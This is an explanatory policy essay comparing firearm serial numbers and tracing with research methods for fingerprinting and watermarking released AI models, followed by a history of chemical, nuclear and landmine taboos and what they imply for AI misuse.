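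The group has not yet agreed on any technical standard. At the closing meeting, its chair, Michael Kanu of Sierra Leone, read out a summary of the discussion that he said did not represent a consensus. For modular guns, some states wanted each manufacturer to choose one main component, and only that component's serial number would create an entry in national databases. They disagreed about the value of marking the other parts. The group also discussed making erased serial numbers easier to recover by stamping them or marking them mechanically in some other way, and using lasers only for less important marks.

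Some states described laws against downloading or possessing design files for printed guns, and others discussed software that would stop a printer from making gun parts. Some warned against neglecting ordinary diversion, which seems sensible given how many factory-made guns are already available. The expert group meets again in 2028 and must agree on its recommendations by consensus no later than 2030.

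The wider meeting adopted its final document by 128 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing session. States resolved to take measures against illicit manufacture, trade and diversion, but a late amendment made these measures subject to each state's own constitution and laws. The United States and Iran had wanted separate votes on several paragraphs, which the meeting rejected by 94 votes to 3. The United States objected to language on technology transfer and gender, and Iran to references to trafficking by sea, among other things. Either country could block the expert group's recommendations by refusing to join a consensus, even though neither dispute was about how to mark a gun.

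Some advocates for gun owners distrust the whole process. Shooting News Weekly's *‘We Have Lawyers’* argues that the process is really meant to isolate the firearms industry without a formal ban, and that the UN will use the study of erased marks to justify stricter marking rules. The study may well lead to such rules, but requiring deeper serial numbers would not stop anyone from lawfully buying a gun.

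### After the trace

Tracing mainly helps to prevent the next diversion. IANSA's *Marking and Tracing* (2021) counts prosecuting those responsible and preventing similar losses as part of success. A trace only produces information, so prevention depends on a government acting on it, for example by dismissing an armourer, improving its locks or refusing further exports to a buyer who has passed weapons on.

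Tracing doesn't disarm the people who already have guns. The police normally need the weapon, or at least a clear record of its marks, to start a trace. In the earlier example, they seized one rifle and learned where 40 others had probably come from, but not who had them. Taking guns out of circulation requires separate work, such as searches, buy-back schemes and disarmament after a war. In the UN's latest reports, 52 states said they had collected about 464,000 weapons, or roughly one for every 1,850 guns in civilian hands worldwide.

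Tracing also depends on each gun having only one holder at a time. A released AI model has many holders at once, so registries and fingerprints for models can't rely on a single chain of custody.

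## Identifying copies and descendants of released models

A gun's serial number can help police learn which gun they have, who lawfully held it and who used it in a crime. Researchers can often show that a published AI model descends from Kimi K3, for example, even if its distributor has renamed it. But their tests can't show who else has a copy or who used one to break into a network.

### Inserted marks and inherited traits

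A tester can identify a model by a mark that the developer inserted before release or by traits that the model acquired during ordinary training. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the mark a watermark and the traits a fingerprint. To check a watermark, the tester needs a secret, such as a question that the developer trained the model to answer in an unusual way. To check a fingerprint, the tester measures how similar two models are, so the result is usually probabilistic. Researchers often mix up the two terms. For example, a well-known method called "instructional fingerprinting" inserts a secret response, so it is a watermark by this definition.

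Some tests need the model's weights or internal calculations, while others need only its answers. Anyone can test the weights of a derivative posted on Hugging Face. If a company offers a suspect model only through its website, outsiders can test only its answers. If a person runs a model at home, outsiders can't examine its weights or its answers.

Developers can't add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded. Fingerprints don't have this problem, so they are the only option for most of the models now in circulation.

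### A fingerprint made from refusals

Developers train most chat models to refuse some requests, and these refusals leave a pattern in the models' internal calculations. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses that pattern to identify a model's family. Xu and Sheng give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The model processes each request through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, or vector. For each layer, they average the vectors from the harmful requests and subtract the average for the harmless ones. They scale the difference to a length of one, average the results over the middle 90% of the layers, and scale again. The result is a single vector for the whole model.

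They compare two models by cosine similarity. For vectors of length one, this means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a score near 0 means that they have nothing in common. Real fingerprints have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an illustration:

- (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6): 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96
- (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6): 0.48 − 0.48 = 0

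Xu and Sheng tested 76 derivative models from six families and matched every one to the right family. Quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely, hardly affected the fingerprint, leaving similarities of 0.97 to 0.99. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, lowered the similarity to between 0.67 and 0.79. No pair among eight models trained independently by different organisations scored above 0.04.

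Heavier changes weakened the fingerprint. A pruned Llama model, with many of its weights removed, scored only about 0.3 against other Llama derivatives. Two models altered to stop refusing requests scored about 0.5. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering. But a middling score may not indicate tampering, since another Llama derivative, which DeepSeek had trained on a stronger model's answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against most of its relatives.

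The 76 derivatives were among the most popular on Hugging Face, and their makers mostly had no reason to hide the models' origins. Xu and Sheng did not test the method against someone trying to disguise a model. The method also identifies only a model's family. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first without release dates or training records.

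### Why unrelated models can look like relatives

Choosing the closest of six families is easier than recognising that a model belongs to none of them. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, an older method called REEF also identified the right family every time. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested REEF on 672 pairs of unrelated models. At its usual cut-off of 0.5, REEF classified every pair as related. Two similar methods misclassified 97.9% and 71.4% of the pairs.

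REEF compares the internal activations of two models as they process the same texts. With only 200 texts and thousands of activations for each, the usual formula exaggerates the similarity. Tang and colleagues found that it gave two sets of random numbers a score of 0.976. A corrected formula reduced that to 0.001, but seven unrelated language models still averaged 0.69. Models trained on similar text seem to represent it in similar ways, even if they share no weights.

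Tang and colleagues instead follow how the numbers change from layer to layer, which they call a computational trajectory. For each of 200 test texts, they record three things at every layer:

- how much the layer changes the numbers, relative to their size
- how that differs from the previous layer's change
- how far the numbers have moved from their starting point

The method subtracts the average for each layer, puts the three measures on a common scale and compares two models by cosine similarity. In a test on 56 models from seven families, it correctly sorted all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs at the same cut-off of 0.5. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average, and unrelated pairs 0.248. The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods, because at least one of them might have done better with a higher cut-off.

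The trajectory fingerprint survived fine-tuning on up to 700 billion tokens, as well as pruning, quantisation and merging. It also withstood evasion attempts by someone who knew the method, as long as the owner's test texts stayed secret. But it needs access to the model's internal calculations, and the test counted any two members of a family as related, so it did not identify exact parents.

Even with no false matches in 672 unrelated pairs, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ 672, or 0.45%, if the pairs were independent. At that rate, a search through 1,000 registered models might produce four or five false matches. The real uncertainty is greater because the same 56 models appear in many of the pairs. Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how many true relatives a test finds at a stated rate of false matches, which would make such claims easier to compare.

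Shared training data can also mislead a test. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 open models 250 unfinished texts, such as "The capital of France is", and listed each model's 20 most probable next tokens for each text. They measured similarity by Jaccard overlap, the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two. Two lists of 20 that share 8 tokens have an overlap of 8 ÷ 32, or 0.25.

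Overlap averaged 0.22 between models with no documented relationship, 0.39 between fine-tuned models and the models they came from, and 0.48 between separate models trained on identical data. The last two figures come from only three pairs each, though tests on other models also found high scores when the training data was the same. A high overlap can therefore result from shared training data instead of shared weights.

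TokenPrint is also better at identifying a model's family than its exact parent. Wu and colleagues tested it on five models that DeepSeek had built from known Qwen and Llama models, with 33 candidates for each. The true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four. Quantisation had fairly little effect on the rankings. A version that uses only the model's final predictions scored a related pair above an unrelated one about 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues set no cut-off for declaring two models related, and they warn against treating a score alone as proof.

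If the weights are available, a tester can rule out shared training data as the explanation for two models' similarity. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test for whether two models began training from separate random weights. Under certain assumptions about training, the test gives the exact probability of seeing so much similarity by chance, whatever data the developers used. It found every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. A more robust version works despite attempts to disguise a model's origin and can identify which components two models share, but it doesn't give exact probabilities.

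### A lineage dispute in South Korea

A false match can damage a company. Around the start of 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that its rival Upstage had built its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. KoreaTechDesk reported that he based this on a 96.8% cosine similarity between certain weights, the LayerNorm parameters. The accusation mattered because Upstage was competing to develop a Korean national model.

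Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later explained why such a figure, which it gave as 0.99, may mean little. Most of these weights are positive in any model, and lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) score about 0.98, although the first list decreases and the second increases. The score is useful only when compared with scores for other pairs of models.

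Upstage answered on 2 January, when its chief executive showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government, according to Digital Today. Such records are probably the best reply to a false accusation, but only if the company has kept them and will let others see them.

### Tests that need only a model's answers

The simplest test of answers counts how often two models agree. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), the tester gives the suspect and its supposed parent the same random prompts, and records how often they produce the same next token. The tester then looks at the agreement rates of unrelated control models with similar abilities. Suppose that the suspect agrees with the supposed parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and a control agrees on 500. The average rate is 56%, and a standard z-test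 gives:

z = (0.62 − 0.50) ÷ √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 1,000) = about 5.4

A gap this large would almost never arise by chance, but the calculation doesn't explain what caused it. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that shared training data could produce such a gap, so the test's reliability depends on its controls.

A watermark can give clearer evidence because the developer chooses something that other models are unlikely to do. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a semantic fingerprint, but it is a watermark because the developer inserts the mark. The developer picks a subject, such as mathematics, and a secret set of sentence structures for stating conclusions. Another model writes answers that use these structures, and software discards any that don't fit. The developer then fine-tunes its own model on an equal mixture of marked and ordinary answers.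 The wording can vary between answers because the mark is in how the parts of the conclusion relate to each other.

To test a suspect, the developer asks it 100 new maths questions and counts the conclusions that use the secret structures. Unmarked models sometimes use them by accident. Sun and colleagues put that rate at no more than 2.95% and wanted at most one false match in 1,000 tests, which gives a threshold of:

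(100 × 0.0295) + √(50 × ln 1,000) = 2.95 + 18.6 = 21.5, rounded up to 22

A model with more than 22 marked answers counts as a match. Sun and colleagues tested three small models under 19 conditions each, including quantisation, pruning and rewording of the answers, and found the mark in all 57 cases. None of the three unmarked models matched, but three is far too few to measure the false-match rate, so confidence in the method depends mainly on the calculation.

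The mark can also pass to a new model through distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a marked model. When only 5% of those answers were about maths, the student gave 57 marked answers out of 100. When none were about maths, the test didn't detect the mark.

If the developer uses different structures for each release, a match identifies the release as well as the family. A match doesn't show whether the suspect model contains the original weights or was only trained on the original's answers. A model might also test positive because its developer unknowingly collected such answers from the web.

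### Comparing models with guns

These tests do some of the work of a serial number, but published models lack most of the other things that make tracing possible.

| Part of the system | Gun | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A serial number for each gun | The same weights in every copy |
| Marking | At manufacture, import and some later transfers | Before release |
| Records of holders | Maker, importer, and armoury or shop | Partial download records |
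| Requests for information | States have promised to respond | No general duty to respond |
| End of a successful trace | The point where the gun left lawful hands | A release or a family of models |

There is usually no diversion to find with a published model, because a criminal downloads K3 the same way as everyone else.

Repositories could require users to identify themselves, but this would not show who received a file afterwards. Some releases also bypass repositories. 404 Media's *260 million AI company releases chatbot that gives detailed instructions* describes how the French company Mistral published a model through a magnet link to a torrent. No central site has a complete list of those downloads. Registering every user would also be a serious intrusion, and criminals could easily avoid being listed.

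Registering models would be easier than registering their holders. The European Open Source AI Index's *Solar* page, for example, lists Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the base of an earlier Upstage model. Such entries depend on what developers disclose, but fingerprints could help check them. Xu and Sheng propose a registry of fingerprints for approved models and a power for regulators to demand temporary access to a suspect model's weights. A trusted third party could hold the fingerprints of closed models. Storage would be no obstacle, since Tang and colleagues' method uses less than 0.3 megabytes per model, or about 30 gigabytes for 100,000 models.

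A registry like this could help enforce a ban on models built from Chinese ones, because officials would need to know only a model's family. It could also help a repository recognise a criminal derivative that someone had re-uploaded under a new name.

### Marking each licensed copy

A developer that shares weights with selected customers can mark each copy differently, which comes closer to a serial number. *EmbTracker* (2026), which deals with models that several organisations train together, explains that a mark common to all copies can prove that a leaked model came from the group but not which member leaked it.

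In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the marks are secret questions with unusual answers. The developer gives each copy a random selection of marks, so copies share some of them. Suppose there are 1,000 marks and each copy has a 50% chance of getting each one. A leaked copy will give the unusual answer to about 500 of the questions. For each of those answers, the developer adds a point to every customer whose copy has that mark. The customer who leaked the copy scores about 500, while an innocent customer scores about 250.

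Customers who work together could compare their copies to avoid detection, which is one reason to use so many overlapping marks. *ZK-Trace* (2026) tested a different marking scheme against a simple form of such collusion, using small models that don't process language. The scheme identified the source of all 160 single copies and traced 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies, without naming an innocent holder. These results may not carry over to large language models or to bigger groups of customers.

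In 2024, a copy of an early model that Mistral had given to a few customers appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of one customer had leaked a watermarked version, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The watermark may not have been what identified the customer, since Mistral could have found out in another way.

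A mark unique to each recipient's copy can reveal where a leak began, as a gun trace can lead to a particular armoury. The mark is much less useful after the leak, because everyone who downloads the leaked copy gets the same one. A public repository could in principle mark each download separately, but it would have to identify every user.

### Finding out who used a model

Suppose police seize a server that someone used to attack a hospital, and find a modified model on it. A fingerprint shows that the model descends from K3, but this hardly narrows the list of suspects, because anyone could have downloaded K3. The police will learn more from the server's payment and login records, or from a hosting company's identity checks.

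If investigators never find the server, they have only what the attacker left behind, such as a few commands or fraudulent emails. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test for whether a text came from a particular model, based on the order of the model's training documents. The developer can run the test privately, but outsiders can run it only if the developer discloses at least part of that order. The test can also require a lot of text, and investigators can't ask an attacker for more. Even a clear result wouldn't identify the person who used the model.

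Identifying the model can still help connect cases. If police found the same unusual derivative on servers used in two attacks, they would have reason to look for a common supplier, as they would if two stolen rifles came from the same armoury.

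## Weapons taboos when the means are easy to get

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a weapon is unacceptable whatever its military value. If that belief is strong enough, most people who hold the weapon may refuse to use it, even when it is easy to get and police can't find out who has it. Poison gas is the usual example. Since the First World War, any country with a chemical industry has been able to make it, but few armies have used it. Nuclear weapons are much harder to get, but no state has used one in war since 1945.

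Scholars mostly agree that states have held back from using these weapons, but disagree about why. Governments may have thought the weapons shameful, feared retaliation in kind, or doubted that they were worth using. The reason matters for a technology that anyone can download, because only shame would restrain a person who finds a weapon useful and has no retaliation to fear.

### How poison gas came to seem different

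The political scientist Richard Price argues that the stigma on gas grew partly by accident. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald describe how a conference at The Hague in 1899 banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one. The delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered. When Germany released chlorine in 1915, it argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery.

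After the First World War, chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what future gas attacks could do. Opponents of gas warfare repeated these frightening claims, which led to new efforts to ban gas. Delegates to the Washington Naval Conference accepted a ban partly because earlier treaties already contained one, and the Geneva Protocol drew on their text. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to any of this without the ban of 1899.

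Arguments in favour of gas also became harder to make in public. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed called gas the humane choice because it would blind an enemy for an hour, whereas shrapnel and bayonets would tear him apart. Iraq made no such argument when it used gas against Iran in the 1980s. It admitted nothing until the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule against using gas. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price suggests that Iraq's denials helped to mark gas as aberrant even as its army used it.

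The taboo against gas did not protect everyone equally. The 1899 ban applied only in wars among the states that had signed it, which thought of themselves as civilised. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and claimed that Ethiopians did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In July 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told critics that they lived on a civilised, peaceful continent and that other people saw the matter differently.

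### Nuclear weapons after Hiroshima

In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Tannenwald argued that deterrence could not fully explain why nobody had used a nuclear weapon in the fifty years since the Second World War. American leaders had not thought they were crossing a line when they used the bomb in August 1945. Their bombers had already burned most of Japan's large cities, and the Tokyo firestorms a few months earlier had caused more destruction than either atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted to drop as many atomic bombs as were ready.

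The stigma developed later, especially once hydrogen bombs seemed out of proportion to any military aim. It came to cover all nuclear weapons, including small battlefield ones. Even plans for peaceful nuclear explosions failed. In 1953 President Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained to colleagues about the taboo on atomic weapons and wanted to break it down. Because he opposed the taboo, his complaint is good evidence that it was a real constraint.

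Tannenwald's other main evidence is the decade after 1945, when the United States had few nuclear rivals. It faced crises over Berlin, Korea, the islands of Quemoy and Matsu near Taiwan, and the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. American leaders considered nuclear strikes in some of these crises but never ordered one. In 1991 the United States effectively ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iraq, which had none, though a small one might have worked well on a desert battlefield.

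Critics object that America's vital interests were never at stake in these cases, so the taboo never faced a hard test. Price and Tannenwald reply that leaders once considered using nuclear weapons over much lesser interests, which most people would now find shocking. They also accept that chance, a shortage of bombs, doubts about effectiveness and the views of allies contributed to non-use.

### Retaliation, usefulness and military habit

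Deterrence is the main alternative to the taboo as an explanation for restraint. In the Second World War both sides warned that they would answer gas with gas, and neither used it against the other in Europe. Price and Tannenwald argue that more than fear was involved. They list as cases of restraint several wars in which the victim could not have retaliated in kind, including the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. They add that American forces did not use gas on Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where it would have been extremely effective. Two of the listed wars are less clear, because American troops used a great deal of tear gas in Vietnam, and Washington accused Soviet forces, on disputed evidence, of using toxic weapons in Afghanistan.

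The wars in which states used gas give some support to the deterrence explanation. Italy used it on Ethiopia, Japan on China and Iraq on Iran, and none of the victims could retaliate on a similar scale when the attacks began. Price can explain Italy's use of gas by its belief that it was fighting an uncivilised people, but the choice of target also fits deterrence.

Price and Tannenwald conclude that people had to see using gas as crossing a special threshold before fear of retaliation could restrain its use. Britain and Germany also feared each other's bombers and submarines, but they attacked cities and merchant ships anyway. Fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas more than the use of firebombs, which killed far more civilians.

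Another explanation, though at most a partial one, is that gas was never very useful. Wind can blow it back, troops need heavy equipment to deliver it, and masks and suits protect against it better than any equipment protects against a shell. Still, military staffs have repeatedly judged that gas would help in some circumstances.

In *Cooperation under Fire* (1995), Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, compared submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities and the use of gas in the Second World War. Governments had tried to restrict all three, and each side could retaliate in kind, yet only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro attributes this to organisational culture, meaning the kind of war each service had prepared for and believed in. British bomber commanders had built their service around bombing an enemy's homeland, while the German army wanted fast advances, which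 gas would slow down.

Price and Tannenwald accept that armies were unprepared for gas warfare, but say that this needs explaining too. They argue that legal and moral opposition between the wars kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. The dispute therefore depends on why officers neglected gas in the 1930s. If they found it disreputable, stigma had influenced the armies themselves, but it mattered much less if they found gas a nuisance. Legro's evidence makes the nuisance explanation hard to dismiss. His account works less well for nuclear weapons, because the American armed forces were fully prepared to use them.

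A taboo and self-interest can also coincide. Tannenwald acknowledges that scholars who explain state behaviour by rational interest could accept that a nuclear taboo exists. They would say that a convention never to use nuclear weapons is plainly sensible because nobody can defend against them. But such a convention would give little protection against someone who could attack without being identified.

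### What Americans say they would accept

Public attitudes to Hiroshima seem to fit the idea of a growing taboo. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, the share of Americans who approved of the bombing fell from 85% just after the war to 45% by 2015. But people can condemn an old decision without having to accept an alternative, so researchers began asking them to choose between nuclear use and something they might like even less.

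In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical laboratory in Syria where al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb. The president could attack it with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the stated odds of success varied among respondents. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. *Atomic Aversion* concludes that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

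*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) bases its survey scenario on the choice President Truman faced. In the scenario, Iran attacks the United States, and another 20,000 American soldiers may die if the United States fights on to win the resulting ground war. The alternative is to bomb an Iranian city in the hope of forcing a surrender. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes*, which draws on an early account of the research, reports that the polling company YouGov surveyed 620 Americans in July 2015.

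About 56% of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. Support was about 48% if the strike would kill 2 million, and 67% if conventional bombs would kill 100,000. The 11-point gap between nuclear and conventional bombs with the same death toll roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" put people off. More people were willing to accept a decision somebody else had made. Stanford News (2017) reports that 60% would approve of killing 2 million Iranians to avoid the invasion.

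In another version, the United States could negotiate an end to the war by letting Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, remain spiritual leader. More than 40% of respondents still preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 people. War on the Rocks took this as a sign of vengeance, since the strike was not needed to end the war.

Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery disputed these conclusions three years later. In their own survey on a war with Iran, over 80% of Americans said that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter works. The two results are compatible, because people can sincerely hold a principle and still drop it when asked to weigh it against the lives of 20,000 of their own soldiers. A separate survey of 1,500 Americans, also led by Carpenter, found that 56% of the general public wanted far stricter conditions for any nuclear launch than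 US policy now sets (UMass Amherst).

The largest of these studies, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), gave the Iran scenario to 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. The share who preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from 13.8% when the scenario mentioned no troop deaths to 50% when it predicted 40,000. Support for a strike that would kill 2 million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, which in the deadlier version meant killing 20,000 Iranians for each American saved.

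Slovic and colleagues see this as evidence against a taboo, because if people thought nuclear use unacceptable, support for it should stay low whatever the stakes. The steady rise does count against an absolute taboo, but about 70% of all choices were for the ground war. Even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, support for nuclear use was lower than Sagan and Valentino had found with 20,000. The difference doesn't show that Americans have become more restrained, because the 2024 respondents were paid volunteers on an online platform, chosen to give equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

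The options offered also changed people's answers. Of the people who first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6% supported it. Slovic and colleagues then added the option of killing 100,000, and support for using one bomb or the other rose to 40%. Some respondents described the smaller strike as a bargain. An adviser could therefore make a nuclear strike more acceptable to a president by listing a worse one beside it.

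Foreign opinion may not restrain leaders much either. Schwartz (2024) quotes a prediction in a 1950 American policy paper that foreigners would condemn US nuclear use more than Americans would. In experiments in the United States and India, he varied which country used the weapon. He wrote in Lawfare that between 37% and 54% of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country, and that support was no lower for use by an ally or partner than for use by their own country. None of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had less reason to worry about retaliation.

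A 2025 essay, *Nuclear Shibboleths*, agrees that this research has produced impressive evidence, but calls its theory problematic. One limit is that the public doesn't decide whether to launch, so a taboo could still work through presidents, military lawyers and officers who have spent careers treating nuclear weapons as a last resort. But the surveys suggest that a leader who wanted to break the taboo in a war with heavy losses could find plenty of public support.

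### Syria and Ukraine

In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. That October, Price (2013) argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* that the attack was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in the civil war denied using them, governments and the public were outraged, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Later events counted against his argument. Syria's government kept using chlorine, and in April 2017 its aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW has identified Syria's armed forces as the perpetrators in four investigation reports, published between April 2020 and January 2026, and says that Syria's original weapons declaration was inaccurate and incomplete. The United States fired missiles at Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Russia vetoed the renewal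 of a UN investigation. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after Ghouta.

Price is right that denial is evidence that the norm still matters, since a government that lies about using gas expects to lose by admitting it. But if every outcry also counts as proof of the norm, each new attack would seem to confirm it and nothing could ever show it failing. Better tests are whether the offender stopped, whether its allies protected it and whether other armies followed. Syria didn't stop and Russia protected it, so punishment failed, but no government has openly adopted gas as an ordinary weapon. After rebels overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024, the new authorities accepted the OPCW's investigation team for the first time and handed over 34 boxes of documents. They evidently expected to gain from breaking with the old policy.

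The war in Ukraine has tested the ban on milder chemical agents. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW did not say who had used it. The United States has accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said that Russian use of such chemicals had become widespread. Russia denies this and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks.

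Russia has faced some consequences over these accusations. Britain imposed sanctions on the Russian troops it held responsible, and Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in a 2023 vote. But the reported attacks continued. Tear gas may be a particularly weak point in the taboo because police around the world use it, so soldiers may not feel they are doing something unthinkable. If an army gets used to forcing people out of trenches with tear gas, using stronger chemicals may seem like a small step.

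### Leaving the landmine treaty

Syria and Russia denied violating the ban on chemical weapons, but several European governments have openly rejected the ban on landmines. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which injure civilians long after a war is over. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave formal notice of withdrawal in 2025, and their withdrawals took effect after the required six months, between December 2025 and February 2026. The five governments argued that Russia, which never joined, was using mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and that they might need mines to defend their own borders.

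Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a state at war remains bound by the treaty until the fighting ends. In July 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty, though the text has no provision for suspension.

Lamberth and Scharre counted the landmine ban among the successful absolute prohibitions, which are easier to follow and attach more stigma to a weapon than rules with exceptions. The withdrawals from the treaty suggest that even a simple rule can lose support when a weapon's military value rises. About 160 states remain members, but most don't border Russia.

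An open withdrawal may do more harm to a taboo than a secret violation. Iraq and Syria pretended to follow the rule against chemical weapons, which left the rule in place. The five democracies that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty have said that responsible governments may need anti-personnel mines, which makes it harder to shame the next state that wants them. But they followed the treaty's exit procedure, so other states had warning and could still trust them to keep their other agreements.

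### Groups with less reputation to lose

A government that uses gas risks sanctions and the loss of allies. A secret group may have no allies to lose, but some armed groups care about their reputation. Syria's government and rebels both denied using chemical weapons, and the rebels wanted foreign support. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist force in Sri Lanka, attacked an army camp with chlorine in 1990 and rarely if ever used it again. They depended on money from Tamils abroad, whom gas attacks might have repelled. But some of the chlorine had also drifted back onto their own fighters, and that alone would have been enough reason to stop using it.

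Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that carried out the 1995 Tokyo sarin attack, had no such audience to please. Its leaders believed that the world was about to end and that killing could be a religious duty. They denied the attack, but they had reason to fear the police, so the denial is weak evidence that they felt shame. Islamic State was equally unrestrained. One OPCW report attributes chemical weapons use in Syria to the group, which publicised other atrocities to attract recruits.

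If the taboo doesn't bind such groups, something else must explain why they rarely use these weapons. Guns and explosives are easier to get and more reliable. Aum had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production building, yet the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure, and its attempts at biological weapons failed. In 2006 and 2007 insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs, and the explosions killed more people than the gas did. Police also uncover some plots while the plotters are still looking for ingredients.

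Practical difficulty seems to have held back groups like Aum more than stigma did, though it is hard to say how much each mattered. The small number of past attacks is therefore a poor guide to the future. AI could reduce the difficulty by supplying expertise, but it would not make a group like Aum more sensitive to stigma than it was in 1995. The best laboratory trial so far found no clear benefit from AI for beginners.

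### What people could condemn in AI

For a taboo to work, people must be able to recognise the forbidden act, notice when someone commits it, and identify whom to blame. It also helps if they already find the act repugnant. Lamberth and Scharre point out that ancient prohibitions on poison helped produce the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons.

The use of AI to build a weapon of mass killing could inherit the older stigma against such weapons. The public already believes that spreading a disease is wrong, whether or not a model helped to plan it. However, the victims would see an epidemic or a poisoning, and investigators might never learn that a model was involved. If they did, they might identify the model's family without learning who had used it. In practice, the taboo would still apply to the weapon rather than to the use of AI. It would restrain governments and armed groups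 that already avoid such weapons, but have little effect on a group like Aum.

Hacking is a much less promising case for a taboo. A penetration tester and a thief may use the same model to break into the same network, and the only difference is that the tester has permission. Intelligence agencies routinely break into foreign networks, so few governments would sincerely condemn hacking. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before armed forces depend on it, as they did with lasers designed to blind people, but armed forces already depend on hacking.

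A stigma could still attach to some targets, such as hospitals. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, several ransomware gangs promised to leave hospitals alone. Attacks on hospitals continued, partly because other gangs had promised nothing. But the promises show that some criminals worry about how their crimes look, or at least about how hard the police will pursue them.

The release of a model's weights is much easier to observe than the model's misuse, because a developer normally announces it under its own name. But release does not provoke widespread repugnance, since many people see publishing weights as generous. A release can also be harmless or reckless, depending on what the model can do. The chemical and nuclear taboos are simple and make no exception for small weapons, whereas a rule about release would depend on a score on a test that few people understand.

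Condemnation by fellow professionals may be more realistic than a public taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The editing technique was cheap and widely known, but other scientists condemned him almost at once, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. AI researchers could similarly condemn the release of a model trained specifically for weapons work, or of a powerful model that nobody had tested. Their condemnation would influence companies that need to recruit researchers and find customers, but not an anonymous person who uploads an altered copy of a model.

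Merely possessing a model would be the hardest thing to stigmatise, because so many people do it innocently and in private. Governments banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 but banned possession only in 1993, after the stigma on use had grown for decades.

People would also ask whom a campaign against open weights serves. Price and Tannenwald describe how Arab states used the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" against the countries that had popularised it, asking why poorer states should give up chemical weapons while Israel and the great powers kept nuclear ones. If Washington called releasing weights shameful while American companies sold access to closed models, many governments would probably see the campaign as a way to protect those companies from free Chinese models.
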